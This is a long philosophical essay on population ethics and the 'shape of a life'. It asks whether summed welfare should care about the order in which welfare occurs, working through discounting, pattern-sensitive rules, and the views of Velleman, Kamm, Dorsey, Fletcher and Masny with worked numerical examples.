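# Summed welfare and the direction of history in population ethics and AI objectives

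## How welfare is summed, and what a sum leaves out

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, come to exist. Much of it concerns which of two possible histories of the world, each running from the remote past to the remote future, is better. Greaves notes in *Population axiology* that almost everyone in the field describes these histories by listing who lives and how well each life goes for the person living it. The simplest theory built on such a list is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains a larger sum of welfare. "Welfare" means how well things go for someone, whether that consists in pleasure, satisfied desires, knowledge, friendship or something else.

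Critics of the total view mostly attack how it treats population size, and above all the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. A less familiar difficulty is that the total view ignores the order in which welfare occurs. Suppose one history begins in hardship and ends in flourishing, while another runs through the same stages in reverse. If their totals are equal, the total view implies that the two histories are equally good, which many people find hard to believe. Masny calls these histories Improvement and Decline in *The Shape of History*, and remarks that philosophers have argued at length over whether and why humanity is progressing, but have rarely asked whether progress would matter in itself.

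### From periods to lives to histories

Period welfare is how well things go for a person or a population during one stretch of time, which might be a year or a generation. Write w(i,t) for the welfare of person i in period t. The population's welfare in that period is then

W(t) = w(1,t) + w(2,t) + … + w(n,t)

Lifetime welfare is how well a whole life goes for the person who lives it. The simplest formula is a sum over the periods of the life:

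L(i) = w(i,1) + w(i,2) + … + w(i,T)

Many philosophers reject the claim that lifetime welfare is just the aggregate of welfare at each moment. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Fletcher calls those who accept this claim "atomists" and those who think there is more to lifetime welfare "holists". Holists often start from the uphill and downhill lives in David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time*.

The total view adds up the lives:

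A is better than B exactly when L(1) + … + L(n) is larger in A than in B

The total view alone doesn't specify how to calculate each L. A holist could accept it, add up everyone's lifetime welfare, and still hold that an improving life contains more welfare than a declining life made of the same periods. Order stops mattering entirely only when one adds welfare both across people and across the periods of each life. Broome calls this combination "complete utilitarianism" in *The value of living longer*.

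Most of what follows uses the example of a population of constant size that exists for three periods of equal length. Its welfare in successive periods is 2, 5 and 8 in the rising history and 8, 5 and 2 in the falling history, so each history totals 15. For now, every generation lives and dies within a single period, so the dispute between atomists and holists does not arise. Keeping the population constant avoids the separate question of how many people there should be.

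### Why the two histories tie

A rule is time-neutral if it gives the same verdict when the same period welfares are rearranged in time:

V(a, b, c) = V(c, b, a), and likewise for every other ordering

Swapping the first and last entries of the rising history produces the falling history, so every time-neutral rule must rank them equally, whether or not it involves adding. Both histories have an average of 5 and a worst period of 2. A rule that gives priority to badly-off generations by adding the square roots of the three numbers scores each history at about 6.48. Giving more weight to inequality or to the worst off therefore does not break the tie.

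Economists call the same condition "anonymity". *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) traces its formal statement to the economist Peter Diamond in 1965. The condition requires a planner to be indifferent between two streams of welfare if swapping the levels of two generations turns one stream into the other. A single swap turns the rising history into the falling one. The economist Toyotaka Sakai has made an objection close to the one at issue here. *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (2024) reports Sakai's argument that anonymity treats a distribution biased toward the present exactly like one biased toward the future, and so misses part of what fairness between generations involves.

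Anonymity causes a worse problem when there are infinitely many generations, because it then conflicts with standard efficiency axioms, which rank an outcome as better when some generation gains and none loses. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) is one of many attempts to find a weaker efficiency axiom that is compatible with anonymity. With three periods there is no conflict, because the plain total satisfies both anonymity and efficiency.

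### Two ways to break the tie

A rule is trajectory-sensitive if it can rank two outcomes differently when they differ only in the order of their periods. There are two quite different ways to build one, and what divides them is additive separability. A rule has that property when it is a sum in which each part contributes independently of the other parts:

V = v₁(W₁) + v₂(W₂) + v₃(W₃)

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) apply additivity to people, while this formula applies it to periods. Total utilitarianism is additive in their sense because each person contributes their own welfare to the total, but average utilitarianism is not, because how much one more person changes the average depends on everyone else's welfare.

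Nothing in the formula requires v₁, v₂ and v₃ to be the same function. A position-weighted rule exploits that freedom. It counts some dates for more than others and remains a sum. Discounting is the everyday case. A discount factor d is a number between 0 and 1 by which one multiplies welfare for each period of delay:

V = W₁ + d·W₂ + d²·W₃

With d = 0.9, the rising history scores 2 + 4.5 + 6.48 = 12.98 and the falling history scores 8 + 4.5 + 1.62 = 14.12. Discounting breaks the tie in favour of the falling history, and does so for every factor below 1, since the falling history leads by 6 × (1 − d²). The rising history comes out ahead only if the multiplier is above 1. At 1.1 the scores are 17.18 for rising and 15.92 for falling, but welfare then counts for more the later it occurs, and one unit fifty periods from now would outweigh 117 units today.

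A pattern-sensitive rule makes the value of a period depend on what came before or after it. One such rule starts with the total and subtracts half of every drop from one period to the next. The rising history has no drops, so it stays at 15, while the falling history has two drops of 3 and ends up with 12.

No set of weights on dates can reproduce that rule. Suppose the first period is over, and the next two periods can have welfare of either 2 then 9, or 5 then 5. If the first period was 2, the uneven option scores higher, 13 to 12. If the first period was 8, the uneven option scores lower, 16 to 16.5, because welfare falls steeply from 8 to 2. The better option therefore depends on the first period, which is impossible under an additively separable rule because the first period would add the same amount to both options.

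Gérard Debreu proved a general version of this point in 1960. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states the theorem, a complete and transitive ranking of lists with at least three entries has an additive representation if and only if it is strongly separable, meaning that how two lists compare never depends on the entries they share. (A further technical condition applies when there are uncountably many possible lists.) A reversal like the one above violates strong separability, so a ranking that contains one cannot be represented by a sum of this kind.

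Suppose the rule also added half of every rise. Rises and drops would then count at the same rate, so the intermediate steps would cancel, leaving 0.5·W₁ + W₂ + 1.5·W₃. This is a position-weighted sum, even though the addition seems to make the rule more sensitive to pattern.

| Rule | Rising | Falling | Additively separable? | Time-neutral? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 15 | yes | yes |
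| Worst period | 2 | 2 | no | yes |
| Weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 12.98 | 14.12 | yes | no |
| Weights 1, 1.1, 1.21 | 17.18 | 15.92 | yes | no |
| Total minus half of every drop | 15 | 12 | no | no |

Philosophers have defended both approaches, mostly as applied to single lives. Masny calls them the Temporal Location Account, on which goods count for more when they come later, and the Pattern Account, on which improvement is itself a source of value.

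A defender of summing can reply by changing what goes into the sum. The textbook's example is someone who enjoys a glass of wine now and then but not every day. Whether wine on Thursday is desirable depends on whether they had wine on Wednesday, so a plain list of days with and without wine is not separable. If the days are relisted as "wine after a day without", "wine after wine" and so on, each entry includes the relevant fact about the day before. In the same way, "5, after an 8" could be counted as a worse period than "5, after a 2", which would make the drop penalty an ordinary part of the sum.

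Broome calls this kind of move "dispersion" and is wary of it. Anyone who already knows the value of a whole can divide it among the parts, but this doesn't help to find the value of the whole unless each part really has the value assigned to it. For the falling history, the question is whether people in the third period are worse off *because* earlier generations were better off. If they are, their welfare was never 2, and the example needs new numbers. If they are not, the penalty for decline belongs to the history as a whole, and counting it in the third period hides that.

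### Lives as well as dates

A single sum of welfare over people and periods leaves out more than order. Broome's own worry is that it ignores how welfare is distributed into lives. He imagines two worlds in which exactly two people are alive at every moment, all at the same constant level of welfare, but in one world each person lives twice as long. The worlds are identical when compared moment by moment, and their totals are equal. Broome thinks the world of longer lives is plainly better. He concedes that a "separatist" could deny this, perhaps by drawing on Derek Parfit's view that personal identity is not what matters, but he finds the denial too implausible to accept.

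Broome, in *Population, separability, and discounting*, adds a case about equality in which everyone lives for two periods. In one world, some people are at level 1 in both periods and others are at level 2 in both, for lifetime totals of 2 and 4. In the other, each person is at 1 when young and 2 when old, for a lifetime total of 3. At every date both worlds contain one person at 1 and one at 2, so a date-by-date valuation cannot rank the world with equal lifetime totals higher.

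These cases rest on intuitions about longevity and fairness that someone could share while being indifferent to whether welfare rises or falls over time. They matter here because they have a similar structural cause, which is that a sum records amounts of welfare without the connections between them. Discounting does not restore those connections because, as Broome points out, it requires a value for each date to begin with.

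### Sidgwick on dates

The standard case for time-neutrality comes from the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) holds it to be self-evident "that Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He allows that a present good may deserve preference because it is more certain, and that a week ten years from now may matter more than this week if one will have greater means or capacity for happiness by then. But he rules out giving weight to the date itself. He first states the principle for a single life. Later, discussing posterity, he says that the time at which someone exists cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view.

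Jeremy Bentham listed nearness in time among the things that determine a pleasure's value. *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* (2019) observes that Sidgwick rejects this without arguing the point, so his position is closer to an appeal to intuition than an argument. Later philosophers shared the intuition. Brink, in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (2010), cites Frank Ramsey, who called temporal bias "ethically indefensible", and John Rawls, who treated neutrality as part of being rational.

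If Sidgwick is right, position-weighted rules face the same objection whether they favor earlier or later people. Anyone who objects to a factor of 0.9 because it gives people's welfare less weight for being born late should object equally to 1.1, which gives it less weight for being born early. This removes the easiest way to rank the rising history higher.

It is much less clear that Sidgwick's principle counts against pattern-sensitive rules. Brink argues that someone could coherently give equal concern to every part of a life and still hold that an upward course makes the whole life better. The timing of good periods would matter to them only because of what the arrangement contributes to the whole. Brink does not defend this view himself. The same reasoning seems to apply to histories. The rule that subtracts half of every drop fails the rearrangement test, so it is not time-neutral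 as defined above. But it favors no date, since it subtracts the same amount for a fall from 8 to 5 in any century. Sidgwick himself, however, describes the good as "a mathematical whole" made up of parts at different moments, and accepting that description leaves little room for patterns.

Sidgwick noticed that the same quantity of happiness can be distributed among the same number of people in many ways, and that the utilitarian formula does not seem to determine which is best. He therefore added a principle of equality. That principle does not distinguish the rising history from the falling one, because the spread of welfare across generations is the same in both. He did not consider adding a principle about the order in which levels of welfare occur.

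### Three questions about progress

A total of 15 does not show whether welfare improved over time. The list 2, 5, 8 does, and anyone who uses the total can also keep the list. Similarly, a household's total spending for the year does not show which month was expensive, though the monthly figures do. The missing information does not by itself show that the total view undervalues improvement. Its omission is a defect in a theory of value only if that information bears on which history is better.

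No calculation can settle whether progress is valuable in itself. That question is separate from whether progress is valuable for its effects. Progress may bring confidence, better institutions or knowledge that later generations build on. All of these raise somebody's welfare at some date, and the sum includes those gains in full. A defender of the total view can therefore value progress for its effects as much as anyone.

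Effects are hard to keep out of the comparison. Fletcher notes that atomists explain the appeal of an uphill life by suggesting that people fail to hold the totals equal, and the same suspicion applies at least as strongly to histories. Someone who reads 2, 5, 8 will naturally picture a fourth period at 11, and someone who reads 8, 5, 2 will picture one below zero, even though both histories in the example stop after the third period. A preference for the rising history is evidence that progress matters in itself only to the extent that the person who has it believes the histories stop there.

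## Two lives with the same total

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman asks readers to imagine two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, continues through years of setbacks, and ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in disaster and a miserable old age. The best years are equally good in both lives, and the worst years are equally bad. If we score each third of a life, the uphill life might run 2, 5, 8 and the downhill life 8, 5, 2, like the rising and falling histories. Velleman thinks most people would judge the uphill life to be better for the person living it, not just a better story.

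Velleman thinks it is at least reasonable to prefer one of the two lives. That is enough to cast doubt on the view that lifetime welfare is simply a sum, even if the preference isn't correct, because on that view it would be something like an arithmetic error. He also rejects preserving the sum by valuing the whole life first and then dividing that value among its moments.

Velleman supports the preference by considering how people read biographies. If welfare accumulated like money, a happy childhood would permanently raise the lowest total a person could end up with, and an unhappy one would permanently lower the highest. A few chapters in, a reader would think of the subject as already fifteen years ahead or behind. Velleman doubts that anyone reads this way. The argument is not very strong, because a defender of summing can agree that the early years limit the total but reply that, with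 sixty years still to come, the limits are too wide for readers to notice.

Michael Slote had published a similar example in 1982, about a decade before Velleman. One of Slote's politicians spends his early career out of power, reaches high office late, does much good there and dies in office. The other reaches the same office young and does as much good, but soon loses power and never regains it. Slote expected most people to call the late starter more fortunate. Larry Temkin later gave a numerical version in which one life has five twenty-year stretches with welfare levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the other has the same levels in reverse order. Both lives total 250. Temkin points out that if the declining life ended at 12 instead of 10, an additive theory would have to rank it higher.

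Philosophers now call the claim behind these examples the shape of a life hypothesis. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, adopts a broad version, which holds that the order of good and bad times can be a valuable feature of a life as a whole. People who accept the hypothesis disagree a good deal about why the order matters.

### Why uphill might be better

Slote's explanation is that goods count for more when they come later. This rule is position-weighted, since it multiplies each good by a factor that grows with time. Velleman notices that the explanation is ambiguous. Fame might do a person more good at fifty-five than at twenty-five, in which case the later years contain more welfare and an ordinary sum already includes it. Slote disagrees with the additive theorist only if the *same* amount of welfare contributes more to a life when it comes later.

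Velleman doubts that it does. He imagines one of the politicians choosing, without knowing anything else about his life, whether to have his ten successful years in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects the man would be indifferent, and could reasonably prefer to succeed while young. He would care much more if he learned that the later decade would complete a long rise and the earlier one would come just before a collapse. Slote also held, as Fletcher notes, that welfare in childhood and old age counts for less than welfare in the "prime of life". This other weighting by age would favor a life that peaked at forty over one that peaked at eighty.

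Frances Kamm thinks an upward pattern is good in itself, so an incline is better than a decline even when nothing later redeems what went wrong earlier. An example would be winning the lottery after a bad marriage, since the money doesn't make the marriage worthwhile. Hersch and Weltman (2024), in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, find eleven possible reasons for this view in Kamm's work, six of which she endorses. The one they consider most compelling is that as a declining life goes on, its total good rises but its good per unit of life falls. In the life that runs 8, 5, 2, the average so far goes from 8 to 6.5 to 5, while in the life that runs 2, 5, 8, it goes from 2 to 3.5 to 5. Both averages end at 5, so this reason depends on whether the average was rising or falling along the way.

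Joshua Glasgow holds that becoming better off is good in itself and becoming worse off is bad in itself, in addition to the value of the state one ends up in. He compares a year that begins in loneliness and unemployment and ends with love and a good job to the same year in reverse. Luck causes the changes in both years, and everything else is equal. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, quotes the example and agrees that the improving year is preferable, but rejects Glasgow's explanation. Dorsey treats Kamm and Glasgow as holding a single view, but their views are worth separating because the value Glasgow attaches to each gain and loss can be added up.

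Velleman's own explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. He asks why people think it important to learn from their misfortunes. If only the sum mattered, an equally valuable lesson from a book would offset a personal tragedy just as well. Velleman thinks that learning from the tragedy does more than offset it, because the tragedy becomes part of the person's progress.

Velleman's example of two marriages makes the same point with two lives that have the same slope. In one life, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows at once. In the other, the couple work through the ten unhappy years and become happy together. He stipulates that the person is equally well off on every day of both lives, but thinks the second may well be better because the bad years laid the foundation for the good ones instead of being wasted. If he is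 right, a formula that uses only the sequence of welfare levels can't capture the difference, even if it accounts for their order, because both lives could have the same sequence, such as 2, 8.

Dorsey and Kauppinen try to identify which relations between events matter. For Dorsey, they are mainly those that make up long-term projects and achievements. An upward slope is then a sign of a good life but doesn't make it good, much as a rising temperature is a sign of an infection. Kauppinen proposes calculating an event's narrative value from how much it helps or hinders the person's goals, how valuable those goals are, and how far the person deserves success through their own efforts and abilities. For someone trying to save the mountain gorillas in the Congo, a successful fundraiser has positive narrative value and catching a tropical disease has negative value. Kauppinen admits that nobody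 knows how to measure an event's contribution to a goal precisely, so the calculation is more a guide to judgment than a way of producing scores.

Dorsey's best evidence against Slote, Kamm and Glasgow comes from cases where welfare rises or falls but no projects are involved. Suppose two people spend their whole lives attached to machines that stimulate pleasure. One person's pleasure increases slightly twice a year and the other's decreases, but the total is the same. Dorsey can't see how the order could matter. He reaches the same conclusion about a weekend that starts with a great Friday night and continues with a hangover, compared with one that starts with the hangover and ends with a great Sunday night. Real careers also support his view. The football player John Riggins was at his peak at thirty-three, while Jack McKeon won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies. It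 would be odd to think McKeon's life better just because his success came later.

Fletcher supports the opposite conclusion with the case of children whose conditions will end their lives very early, before they can have anything like a career or a long-term project. It still seems better for such a child's life to improve than to deteriorate. Fletcher also thinks Dorsey's machines are misleading because they deliver only pleasure. If they also delivered pain, a life that ended in pain would seem worse than one that began with it.

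These intuitions conflict, and neither side can settle the matter. Dorsey's cases show that how strongly people prefer the uphill life depends on what the good and bad times consist of, which is hard to explain if an upward slope is valuable regardless of what is improving. Fletcher's case shows that projects are probably not the whole explanation.

### What a bonus for improvement comes to

Glasgow's account is the easiest of the four to express as a formula. In its simplest version, every unit gained from one period to the next adds k to the value of the life, and every unit lost subtracts k. For a life with T periods,

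V = (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_T) + k[(W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + … + (W_T − W_{T−1})]

Inside the square brackets, W₂ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So does every other level except the first and the last. They all cancel, leaving

V = total + k(W_T − W₁)

or, collecting the terms for each period,

V = (1 − k)W₁ + W₂ + … + W_{T−1} + (1 + k)W_T

A linear bonus for improvement only changes the weights of the first and last periods, whatever the value of k, as with the half-unit bonus and penalty in the previous section. It is closer to Slote's view than to the idea that each gain and loss matters.

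The bonus also doesn't depend on what happens between the first period and the last. A life that runs 2, 4, 6, 8 and a life that runs 2, 8, 2, 8 both total 20, and both receive a bonus of 6k, even though the person in the second life lost everything they had gained and had to win it back. Measuring welfare over shorter periods makes the result stranger. If the periods are days, the bonus depends only on the first and last days of life, and how a baby felt on the day it was born has little to do with whether its life improved.

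Even a small k can reverse the ranking in Temkin's example. When the declining life ends at 12, it scores 252 − 78k, and the improving life scores 250 + 80k. The improving life is better whenever k is above about 0.013.

If k is above 1, the weight on the first period becomes negative, so a more miserable childhood would make a life better overall. Glasgow suggests that the value of a sequence's shape should always be smaller than the difference in welfare between its first and last moments. This limit avoids the problem by keeping k below 1 in the formula. Making the first period one unit worse then lowers the sum of welfare by one unit and raises the value of the shape by only k.

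Hersch and Weltman object that this concession would make total welfare always take priority over shape. The linear rule doesn't have that consequence. With k = 0.5, a life of 8, 5, 2 has a total of 15 and a score of 12, while a life of 5, 5, 4 has a total of 14 and a score of 13.5, so the life with less total welfare ranks higher. A limit on k ensures that making the beginning of a life worse doesn't by itself improve the life, but it still allows a better ending to outweigh a loss of total welfare.

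Fletcher objects that the limit looks too convenient. He asks why even a tiny reduction in welfare should always outweigh the value of an uphill shape. Under the linear rule, this is because a tiny reduction at the start also produces only a tiny bonus.

But Fletcher's examples raise a harder problem. In one, a person who has lost all memory of the first half of their life pays someone to investigate it, and the investigator calls to say, "Good news, your early life was horrible." In another, parents move to a duller town so that their child's life will have room to improve. Fletcher argues that these people have no reason to want a worse beginning, not even a weak one that the lost welfare outweighs. The term −kW₁ in the formula implies that they do have such a reason, and making k smaller weakens that reason without removing it.

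Fletcher's own proposal removes it by giving extra weight to welfare at the end of a life and leaving the weight of the beginning unchanged. If the last period counts 1.2 times as much as the others, the life that runs 2, 5, 8 scores 16.6 and the life that runs 8, 5, 2 scores 15.4, with no bonus for an unhappy start. Fletcher means a much shorter ending than a third of a life, perhaps only the final hours. He supports the view with a case in which two strangers are in equally severe pain, one in the middle of life and one about to die, and there is only one dose of painkiller. He thinks there is at least a tie-breaking reason to give it to the dying stranger, even though relief in mid-life could have further benefits. Many people would agree, though some may do so out of sympathy for the dying person, without a view about which choice produces the better lifetime.

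Giving extra weight to endings has a drawback that the linear rule shares. With k = 0.5, the life that runs 2, 5, 8 scores 18. Adding a fourth period at 2, which is above zero and so worth living, removes the bonus and lowers the score to 17, so the rule implies that the person would have done better to die earlier. Fletcher accepts an implication of this kind, and points out that some people would willingly give up a few last days of barely conscious pleasure. Because his endings are so short, his view need not imply much more than that, whereas the linear rule, applied to thirds of a life, implies that it would be better to give up decades.

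Someone who wants every gain and loss to count can avoid the cancellation by making losses weigh more than gains. If each unit of gain adds g and each unit of loss subtracts a larger amount l, then

V = total + g(W_T − W₁) − (l − g) × (sum of all drops)

The last term depends on the life's route. With g = 0.2 and l = 0.5, the steady climb 2, 4, 6, 8 scores 21.2, while 2, 8, 2, 8 scores 19.4. A bonus that depended on the speed of each change would also make the score depend on the route. Glasgow doesn't commit to equal linear weights, and Fletcher warns that Glasgow's full view may be more complicated than the simple version. The derivation doesn't refute that full view, but it does rule out the most natural way of expressing it arithmetically.

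### Whether the totals are really equal

Fred Feldman, a hedonist who thinks a life is as good as the pleasure minus the pain in it, gives the fullest version of the atomists' reply that people fail to hold the totals equal. If the two people notice the direction of their lives, he argues, one enjoys the improvement and the other suffers over the decline, so the uphill life contains more pleasure. He finds it implausible that the direction affects how well their lives went if they don't notice it. He also suspects that people confuse the pleasure of contemplating an uphill life with the pleasure of living it, or its beauty with its value to the person living it.

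Feldman's two options do not cover every case. Glasgow objects that two people might notice and care about the direction of their lives and still have equal totals, because other pleasures and pains make up the difference. Velleman thinks that people asked why they preferred the uphill life would say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse, not that the joys of age are greater than those of childhood. But people can be wrong about the sources of their preferences, so what they would say is weak evidence about whether they had held the totals fixed. Kauppinen reports that he still prefers the uphill life after deliberately trying to hold the totals fixed. Feldman's reply therefore makes quick reactions to these cases less trustworthy, but it does not show that a careful reaction must be mistaken.

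Hersch and Weltman explain the preference better, without assuming hedonism or accusing anyone of confusion. They borrow Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and grows younger. Forwards Button lives in the usual order and has 2 units of welfare in infancy, then 5, 10, 15 and 20 in old age. Backwards Button lives through the same stages in reverse, so each life totals 52 units.

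At any point in his life, it makes sense for Backwards Button to wish he could exchange his future for Forwards Button's. If he switched after two stages, he would have 20 and 15 behind him and 10, 15 and 20 to come, for a total of 80. Forwards Button would end up with only 24 if he switched to Backwards Button's future at the same point. People in the middle of their lives also want good things ahead of them and bad things behind them. These attitudes all favor the uphill life at every moment, but none of them requires slope itself to have value. Someone on a downward course would be just as right to want a life that levelled off, or one shaped like a V.

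The explanation works because people only ever consider their lives while living them. They would probably prefer the uphill life even if its shape were worthless, so the preference is poor evidence that shape has value. But the explanation isn't evidence that shape has no value. Velleman compares two whole lives, with nothing left to hope for in either, so wanting good things to lie ahead doesn't settle which is better.

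Hersch and Weltman's other arguments are less successful. They imagine a genie offering to replace five years of past suffering with five happy years, and observe that nobody would refuse in order to keep an uphill slope. But the offer increases the total, so anyone who accepts a linear bonus with k below 1 would take it too. They also argue that Forwards Button has as much cause for regret as Backwards Button, because he misses out at the beginning on exactly as much as Backwards Button later loses. Glasgow would presumably answer that losing something is worse than never having had it, which is the point in dispute.

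Hersch and Weltman use fiction to consider whole lives from the outside. In Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", the narrator knows her future and embraces a life that will contain a tragedy, because of the good that comes before it. In the film *Tenet*, the same events begin a friendship for one man and end it for the other. Hersch and Weltman see no reason why the events should be worth more to one friend than to the other. These examples make it easier to imagine caring about the contents of a life and not their order. They do much less to show that order is unimportant in an ordinary life, since time runs in the same direction for everyone living one.

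### Putting shape into the sum

Dorsey accepts that shape matters but argues that an additive theory can accommodate it. Velleman assumes that how well someone is doing at a moment depends only on what is happening then, and Dorsey sees no reason to assume this. Winning the Heisman Trophy, the prize for the best player in college football, would surely be worth less at that moment to someone who wandered into the theater and happened to win it than to a player who had trained for it for years. If a moment's value can depend on its relations to other events, those relations can affect the value of a life even if that value is the sum of the values of its moments. Kauppinen's calculation is similar, because the value of an early effort depends partly on what it later leads to.

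This is a version of the "dispersion" that Broome distrusts. In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, Brown argues that it requires more than Dorsey thinks. To keep lifetime welfare a sum, Dorsey must show that narrative relations can affect the value of moments, and must also hold that they have no other effect on the value of a life. Otherwise, they would contribute something that the moments leave out.

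Dorsey must also accept that later events can change how well off someone was earlier. Brown imagines that the athlete who earned the trophy boasts about it so unbearably a year later that he loses all his friends. It seems wrong to conclude that he was less well off on the night he won than he appeared. Dorsey is willing to accept such effects, and they look more natural in some cases. But they make it impossible to know how well someone is doing until their life is over, which removes much of the appeal of starting from moments.

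Brown's other objection is a dilemma about the original example. Suppose 2, 5, 8 and 8, 5, 2 already include the value of any narrative relations. Then an additive theory implies that both lives are worth 15, and the uphill life isn't better. Suppose instead that the numbers leave narrative value out. Adding it might turn the uphill life into 3, 6, 9, for a total of 18. The uphill life is then better, but only because it contains more welfare, and the two lives no longer have equal totals.

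This is a serious problem for Dorsey if he wants to preserve the intuition exactly as Velleman described it. It matters less to someone who, like Kauppinen, starts by stipulating that the lives are equal only in goods that can be assessed one moment at a time, such as happiness. Brown objects that this redescription assumes part of the theory it is supposed to support. But people who compare the two politicians are responding to descriptions of success, loneliness and scandal, and it is far from obvious that they first work out an all-inclusive welfare score for each year. The dilemma is also not a problem for Hersch and Weltman, who accept Brown's criticism of Dorsey and are willing to say that when an uphill life is better, it is because it contains more welfare.

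Dorsey's proposal therefore shows that the two ideas are consistent, as Brown concedes. But it doesn't vindicate the kind of sum Velleman was attacking, in which one could find out how well each year went without looking at any other year. In Dorsey's sum, the score for a year of training may depend on a trophy won ten years later.

### When a shape could benefit anyone

If an uphill shape is good for a person, when does it benefit them? A headache is bad for someone while it lasts, but a life's shape is spread over the whole life, and no date stands out as the time of the benefit. One response is that shape benefits people without benefiting them at any particular time. Campbell (2015) examines and rejects this response in *When the Shape of a Life Matters*.

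Campbell distinguishes two meanings of "shape". One is the course of basic goods, such as happiness and achievement, over a life. The other is the course of a person's overall welfare, which already counts everything good or bad for them at each moment. He argues that a shape of the first kind can be good or bad for someone at particular times. A child whose happiness will decline for the rest of her life is already unfortunate in that respect, though she may be doing very well on the whole. Similarly, a law student who will never get her degree may be wasting her time now, whatever she believes about her prospects.

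A downward course in happiness and achievement might subtract half a unit from each third of a life, turning 8, 5, 2 into 7.5, 4.5, 1.5, for a total of 13.5. An upward course might add half a unit to each third, turning 2, 5, 8 into 2.5, 5.5, 8.5, for a total of 16.5. An ordinary sum then ranks the upward life higher. The adjusted figures still slope downward in one life and upward in the other, so one might ask whether they should be adjusted again, and then again. Campbell answers that the shape of overall welfare is neither good nor bad for anyone, so the adjustment happens only once.

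His solution needs the same backward influence that Brown finds implausible, since the child's misfortune depends on things that haven't happened yet. Velleman avoids this by assigning the value to the life as a whole. On his view, a failed first marriage can make someone's life worse even if they are no worse off on any day for having given up on it. Whether such undated harms make sense is a difficulty for Velleman, but it does little to help an additive theorist. Anyone persuaded by Campbell's way of dating the benefit will still think the uphill life is better, and will disagree with Velleman only about whether the extra value belongs to particular times or to the whole life.

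## Two histories of humanity with the same total

The idea that improvement is worth something in itself is older than the debate about uphill and downhill lives. Brentano (1952), in *The Foundation and Construction of Ethics*, held that a process leading from worse to better is preferable to the same process in reverse, a principle he called the *bonum progressionis*, or good of progress. The book, published posthumously, is based on lectures he gave in Vienna between 1876 and 1894. Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, cites him for the view that an uphill life is better than a downhill one because it improves. But the principle applies to anything good that can grow or shrink, including the welfare of a population over centuries, so by this principle, the rising history is better than the falling one.

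But Brentano also held that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts (Dewalque 2019, *Brentano's Case for Optimism*). He used this principle to reconcile a good God with the existence of evil. He argued that creation is still going on and will eventually pass any finite degree of perfection, so we should judge the whole and not its present state. A plain sum over periods can't rank the rising history higher, so Brentano can keep both principles only by counting the improvement itself as one more part of the whole.

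In the 1930s Georg Katkov, a later member of Brentano's school, attacked the summing principle. He compared a world containing one entirely good being and one entirely bad being with a world in which both beings are mixed, each more good than bad. Katkov thought it a mistake to prefer the first world, because the goodness of one being can't make up for the badness of another. He concluded that the good of progress holds only within an individual's existence. The restriction makes some sense, because the person who suffers early in an uphill life is the same person who later recovers, while in a rising history some people suffer and others enjoy the recovery.

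### The same people at different times

Masny calls his versions of the rising and falling histories Improvement and Decline. He points out that the same people could exist in both, with the same welfare, only at different times. Suppose that generation A has a welfare of 2, generation B has 5 and generation C has 8. They live in the order A, B, C in Improvement and C, B, A in Decline, and nobody is better off in one history than in the other.

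Anyone who still prefers Improvement must therefore think that one history can be better than another without being better for anyone. A defender of uphill lives doesn't have to accept anything like this, because an uphill life can be better for the person who lives it. The philosopher O'Brien has raised the related worry that a history, unlike a life, has no clear subject, so it is hard to see why narrative structure should add value to it.

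Masny thinks many people have the preference anyway. They would want a god deciding which of the two worlds to create to choose Improvement. They would also hope to learn that some long-dead or extraterrestrial civilisation had improved rather than declined. Masny takes this as a sign that the preference doesn't come from the ordinary wish to have good things ahead of us and bad things behind us.

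He adopts a theory on which the value of a history depends on total welfare and also on impersonal goods such as equality, knowledge, beautiful art and biodiversity. An upward trend in any of these can make a history a case of Improvement. Including impersonal goods matters a great deal, since the total view recognises only welfare.

Masny argues that none of the three leading explanations for the value of an uphill life also explains the value of an uphill history. Whatever explains the first would also explain the second if humanity were enough like a very long-lived person. Toby Ord makes a similar comparison in a book on existential risk, where he scales the million years that a typical mammalian species survives to a life of eighty years, which makes humanity sixteen.

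### Generations that never meet

Slote holds that goods count for more when they come later, and Kamm holds that an upward pattern is good in itself. Both views extend easily to histories. Masny tests them in a world that Johann Frick invented to study our reasons for preventing human extinction. In Frick's world, people lay eggs like mayflies, and each generation dies and disappears without trace before the next one hatches.

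Masny imagines two histories of this world. In one, earthquakes, storms and volcanic eruptions are common at first and then become rarer, so each generation does better than the last. In the other, they become more common, and each generation does worse. No generation can help or harm another, and nobody controls the disasters. Both views imply that the improving history is better, but Masny thinks the two histories are equally good.

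In his other test, Masny imagines a world like ours where languages, art and science remain stable and only people's enjoyment of food changes. In one history, fruit and vegetables start bland and become more delicious over the centuries, and in the other they lose their flavour. The effect on welfare could be large, because people get a great deal of pleasure from eating. He still can't see why it would matter whether the tastier millennium came first or second.

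A defender of Slote or Kamm could restrict the view so that order matters only when generations affect one another, and only for goods other than pleasure. Masny considers these restrictions ad hoc. They would also make the theory of histories differ from the theory of lives, since Kamm prefers a life that improves over time, even when nothing connects the bad years to the good ones.

Neither test is a refutation. Masny grants that some readers won't share his reactions, and intuitions about people who hatch from eggs aren't a very firm basis for a theory. But the mayfly world is useful because it removes every effect of one generation on the next. A preference for improvement should survive this change if people value improvement for its own sake, and disappear if they value it for what it leads to. Masny's preference disappears, so the case he uses against Slote and Kamm is also some evidence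 for the total view.

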